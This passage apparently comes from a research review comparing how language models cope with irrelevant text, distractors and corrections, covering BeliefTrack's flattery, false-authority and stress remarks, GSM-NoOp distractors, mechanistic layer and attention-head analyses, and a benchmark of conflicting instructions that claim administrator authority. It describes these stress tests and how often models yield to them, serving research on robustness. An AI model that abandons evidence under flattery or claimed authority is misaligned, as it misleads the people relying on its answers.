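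The irrelevant text here is very different from the noise in the games. Xu and colleagues wrote remarks of three kinds, and their templates insert the name of a hypothesis that the evidence doesn't support:

- flattery, which praises the model's intuition about the wrong hypothesis;
- claims of authority, which state with certainty that the wrong hypothesis is correct;
- stress, which warns that time is short and that the wrong hypothesis may be the safest choice.

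The host's remarks are irrelevant only because the task defines evidence as the recorded results and tells the model to list whatever fits them. In an ordinary conversation, a confident statement from the host of a guessing game would be good evidence, because the host presumably knows the secret rule. A model that follows the host's remarks is still making a mistake, but it's closer to giving in to a confident objection than to being confused by irrelevant text.

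The two failure rates also have different denominators. The 95.4 per cent is 41 of 43 pairs of conversations, one with remarks and one without, and the 62.7 per cent is 79 of 126 corrections. A failure with remarks counts only if the model succeeded without them. The correction rate has no such condition, so it may include cases the model would have got wrong anyway.

Even harmless remarks would produce some failures, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the model is right with probability p whether or not the remarks are there, the chance that it succeeds without them and fails with them is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Since one failure in three attempts is enough for a case to count as failed, harmless remarks could, if the attempts are independent, produce failures in at most

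1 − (3/4)³ = 58 per cent

of cases. The observed 95.4 per cent is far higher, so the remarks clearly did harm.

Claims of authority caused the most failures in both tasks. Flattery usually came second, and stress had the smallest effect, though it was still visible, especially with circuits. In one transcript, the host said that the only rule still consistent with the evidence was "probably not the answer". The model started to recheck the evidence, lost track of its reasoning and returned an empty list. So a remark can cause a failure without persuading the model to adopt another hypothesis.

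Such remarks also affected larger models. In a pilot of 135 rule-discovery cases that included them, Qwen3.5-plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates between 20.0 and 46.7 per cent. The tracking prompt, which also told Qwen3.5-9B to disregard suggestions and speculation, lowered the model's failure rate on circuits with remarks, but only to 81.4 per cent.

Training helped far more, although none of the training conversations contained any such remarks. After training on circuits, Qwen3.5-9B failed 16.3 per cent of the circuit cases with remarks and 15.9 per cent of those with corrections, almost closing a gap of about 33 points between the two. Training on rules alone reduced failures on circuit cases with remarks to 34.9 per cent. This is probably because a model that has learned to check every hypothesis against the recorded evidence has little need to rely on anyone's opinion about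 the answer. Revision and robustness to this kind of perturbation therefore seem to depend partly on the same skill.

The evidence from the models' activations supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Xu and colleagues derived a direction from the trained model and added it to the activations. This reduced failures with remarks by 48.8 per cent in rule discovery, where they had tuned the method, and by 12.8 per cent on circuits. It reduced failures with corrections by more in both tasks.

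### Distractors in mathematics problems

Researchers tested models with irrelevant text long before they combined such tests with corrections. Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. If we add that five of the eggs are brown, the answer is still 18, but a model that also subtracts those five will answer 8.

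The GSM-IC benchmark (2023) inserted irrelevant sentences into GSM8K problems. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models that reason at length on GSM-IC's hardest cases, where the irrelevant sentence is on the same topic as the question, involves people in similar roles and contains a number close to the right answer. In GSM-NoOp (2024), adding one seemingly relevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent. The researchers concluded that models were matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning.

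Later researchers have also made their distractors hard to dismiss. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used a language model to write long distractors for each question that don't restate the problem or its answer. The Bangla problems in *DAGGER* (2026) contain an average of 2.7 distractors each, which give figures for the same kind of object as the question but about another person or context. A model can't discard these with a simple rule such as ignoring off-topic sentences.

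Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, separated the effect of a distractor's meaning from that of its numbers. They rebuilt GSM-NoOp, whose original problems are not public, and wrote a neutral version of each distracting clause that kept the same number. In Janet's problem, a neutral clause might mention that the market is five minutes away. The neutral clauses hurt Llama-3.3-70B's performance much less than the plausible distractors did, so the irrelevant number isn't the main difficulty.

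They then looked for the layers where the error arises. They took problems that the model solved with the neutral clause but not with the distracting one, and copied its internal representation of the neutral problem into the failing run. Copying it before layer 22 of the model's 80 layers made the right answer as likely as it had been with the neutral clause. By layer 36, copying had almost no effect. Other experiments indicated that the model selects which operations to perform between layers 22 and 36 and fills in the numbers at around layer 40. The distracting clause therefore seems to interfere with the selection of operations, as when a model subtracts the brown eggs.

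Qu and Gomes chose 134 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that pushed against using the distracting clause. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51 per cent of the failures. Doubling a similar number of random heads elsewhere corrected 19 per cent, so some of the wrong answers were unstable and any disturbance could change them. This instability doesn't explain the whole effect of the chosen heads.

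If this account is right, resisting a plausible distractor requires a necessity judgement. The model has to recognise that the number of brown eggs does not affect the answer, just as a player in the games has to recognise which clues are unnecessary. Meaningless fragments in a reply can be ignored without this judgement, which may be one reason why noise reduced performance so little in the games.

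Stronger models handle ordinary distractors well. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) produced 4,473 tests by rewriting the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, the benchmark that includes GSM-NoOp. The first row of the table gives the percentage accuracy on the original problems. The other rows give a weighted accuracy, in which tests with more changed text count for more.

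| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Only GPT-4o mini did badly with irrelevant sentences. Phi-4-mini was much worse at the original problems but did no worse when the sentences were added, so resistance to distractors doesn't depend only on general ability. Since o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, today's leading models probably handle such sentences at least as well.

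Conflicting instructions, which ranged from mild suggestions to commands that claimed to come from an administrator, lowered the performance of all four models. As in BeliefTrack, the evidence in the problem stayed the same, and instructions affected the models more than irrelevant text did.

Golsefid also altered some problems so that they had no answer and the right response was to refuse or point out the fault. All four models did this in 92 to 95 per cent of cases when essential information was missing. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did so in only 7 or 8 per cent of cases and otherwise carried out the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini reached 47 per cent. The instruction to give a final number may have encouraged the models to calculate, but they still flagged missing information under the same instruction. A model should also carry on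 from an impossible premise when a user asks it to suppose that the premise is true, so the low scores may partly reflect a misreading of what the user wanted.

A distractor can also be a false step in the reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted arithmetic errors in partly completed solutions, which lowered accuracy by 18 per cent on average. Gemma 3 4B lost 56 per cent, GPT 5.2 lost 7 and Qwen3 235B lost 3. GPT-4o mini carried a planted error through to its final answer without flagging it. The model can correct such an error by checking the step, because the original problem still contains all the information needed. However, a player who receives a false reply in one of the games may have to wait for the program to correct it.

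### What decides which is harder

Corrections did more harm than irrelevant text in the games and less harm in BeliefTrack. The main reason is probably that the irrelevant text in the games pointed to no particular answer, while BeliefTrack's remarks promoted a wrong one. Golsefid's results support this explanation. On the same set of problems, irrelevant sentences barely lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, while conflicting instructions lowered it by 20 points.

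The scoring rule affects the size of the gap and could even reverse the order. In the games, noise reduced successes by about 7 per cent and a correction reduced them by about 20 per cent. If these were the chances of losing a game the model would otherwise have won, and Fan and colleagues had counted a game as lost when any of three attempts failed, the rates would be about 20 and 48 per cent. The gap would grow from 13 to 29 points with no change in the models.

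BeliefTrack's failure rates also depend on how many turns count. Xu and colleagues score a correction on a single turn, but they add remarks throughout a conversation and treat the whole conversation as one case. With remarks added, 95.4 per cent of cases failed at least once in three attempts. If attempts are independent, about 64 per cent of single conversations failed, which is about 18 per cent a turn over five turns, the length of their published example. The same calculation for corrections gives 28 per cent on the one turn that counts. These figures are rough because errors on successive turns are unlikely to be independent, but they show that a single remark might do less harm than a single correction.

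The choice of baseline matters most when models differ in ability, because a stronger model has more correct answers to lose. Golsefid allows for this by defining a collapse as a fall below 80 per cent of a model's own accuracy on the original problems. o4-mini therefore counts as collapsed when its accuracy falls below about 78 per cent, and Phi-4-mini when its accuracy falls below about 58 per cent.

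A fair comparison would start with cases that a model solves reliably and add one message to each: a neutral remark, a remark that favours a wrong answer, a correction that leaves the answer the same, or a correction that changes it. If the messages were of similar length and in the same place, and the same turn were scored each time, any difference in failure rates would come from the messages' content.
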